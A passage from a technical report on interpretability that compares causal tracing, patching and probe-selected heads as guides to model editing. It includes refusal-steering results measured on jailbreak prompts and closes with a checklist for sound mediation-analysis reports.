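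The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, the usual place to edit, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to change (correlation −0.13). Edit success varied little, averaging above 96% in every tested layer except the last. But the results were similar for other measures of success, including whether the edit carried over to paraphrases, so the lack of variation probably doesn't fully explain the weak relationship between tracing effects and edit success.

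Hase and colleagues then tried other kinds of edit, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Tracing helped most when the edit had to make the model answer the noised prompt correctly, the same situation as in tracing. Even then, it explained only about 3% more of the variance. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information the model stores in others. In their view, tracing may correctly show where a model carries a fact without showing where best to change it.

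Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, examined whether a successful edit shows where a behavior is located. They selected the 16 of 1,024 attention heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a simple vector to these heads made the model more truthful, and doing the same at random heads had much less effect, which would usually count as a successful control. But when they trained the best possible edit for each set, random heads often worked as well as the selected ones, and both worked about as well as training the whole model. Of 24 heads they edited one at a time, 5 were just as effective.

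The simple vectors came from the same activations used to choose the heads, so the first comparison favoured the selected heads. A fair control therefore has to give random components an edit of equal quality. Wang and Veitch located their heads with probes rather than patching, so their results don't count against mediation analysis itself, though they do weaken the case for using a successful edit to confirm the results of mediation analysis.

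*Beyond Shallow Alignment* provides some evidence about safety edits by steering models towards refusal, either at the layers with the largest patching effects or at the layers where the refusal direction was longest relative to the activations. The table shows the change in harmful replies to jailbreak prompts at the greatest steering strength tested.

| Model and training | Layers chosen by patching | Layers chosen by direction length |
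|---|---|---|
| Gemma, example replies | 43.2% → 39.6% | 43.2% → 35.2% |
| Gemma, replies with reasoning | 38.0% → 32.8% | 36.0% → 17.2% |
| Qwen, example replies | 31.2% → 20.4% | 32.8% → 5.6% |
| Qwen, preference pairs | 18.8% → 8.4% | 16.4% → 7.6% |

Patching was a poor guide in the first three cases, though not in the last. One reason may be that late layers can have large patching effects just because the information has already reached the position where the reply begins. A steering vector added at those layers has few later layers to influence. The comparison may also be unfair because, according to the paper's formulas, the added vector is longer where the refusal direction is longer, so the layers chosen by length may simply have been steered more strongly.

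In Qwen, intervening at the layers chosen by direction length also reduced general ability far more, including the fall in MMLU accuracy described above, while intervening at the layers chosen by patching barely reduced it. Steering a single influential head failed in both models where it was tried. In Gemma it barely changed the rate of harmful replies, and in Llama it produced incoherent text. A developer who wants to repair a refusal should therefore test interventions at several places on new prompts, including places that patching did not pick out.

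### What a sound report contains

A reader should be able to find:

- the contrast: what differs between the two prompts, and what stays the same
- the outcome, and how well it predicts complete replies
- the direction of patching: which run received values from which
- the token positions patched, and how the analyst aligned them
- the total effect, including how many pairs have an effect near zero or of the opposite sign
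- both indirect effects, natural and total, so that the interaction is visible
- controls: matched random components or directions, with equally good edits, and tests of ordinary abilities
- intervals from resampling whole prompt pairs
- results on held-out prompts that played no part in choosing or tuning anything
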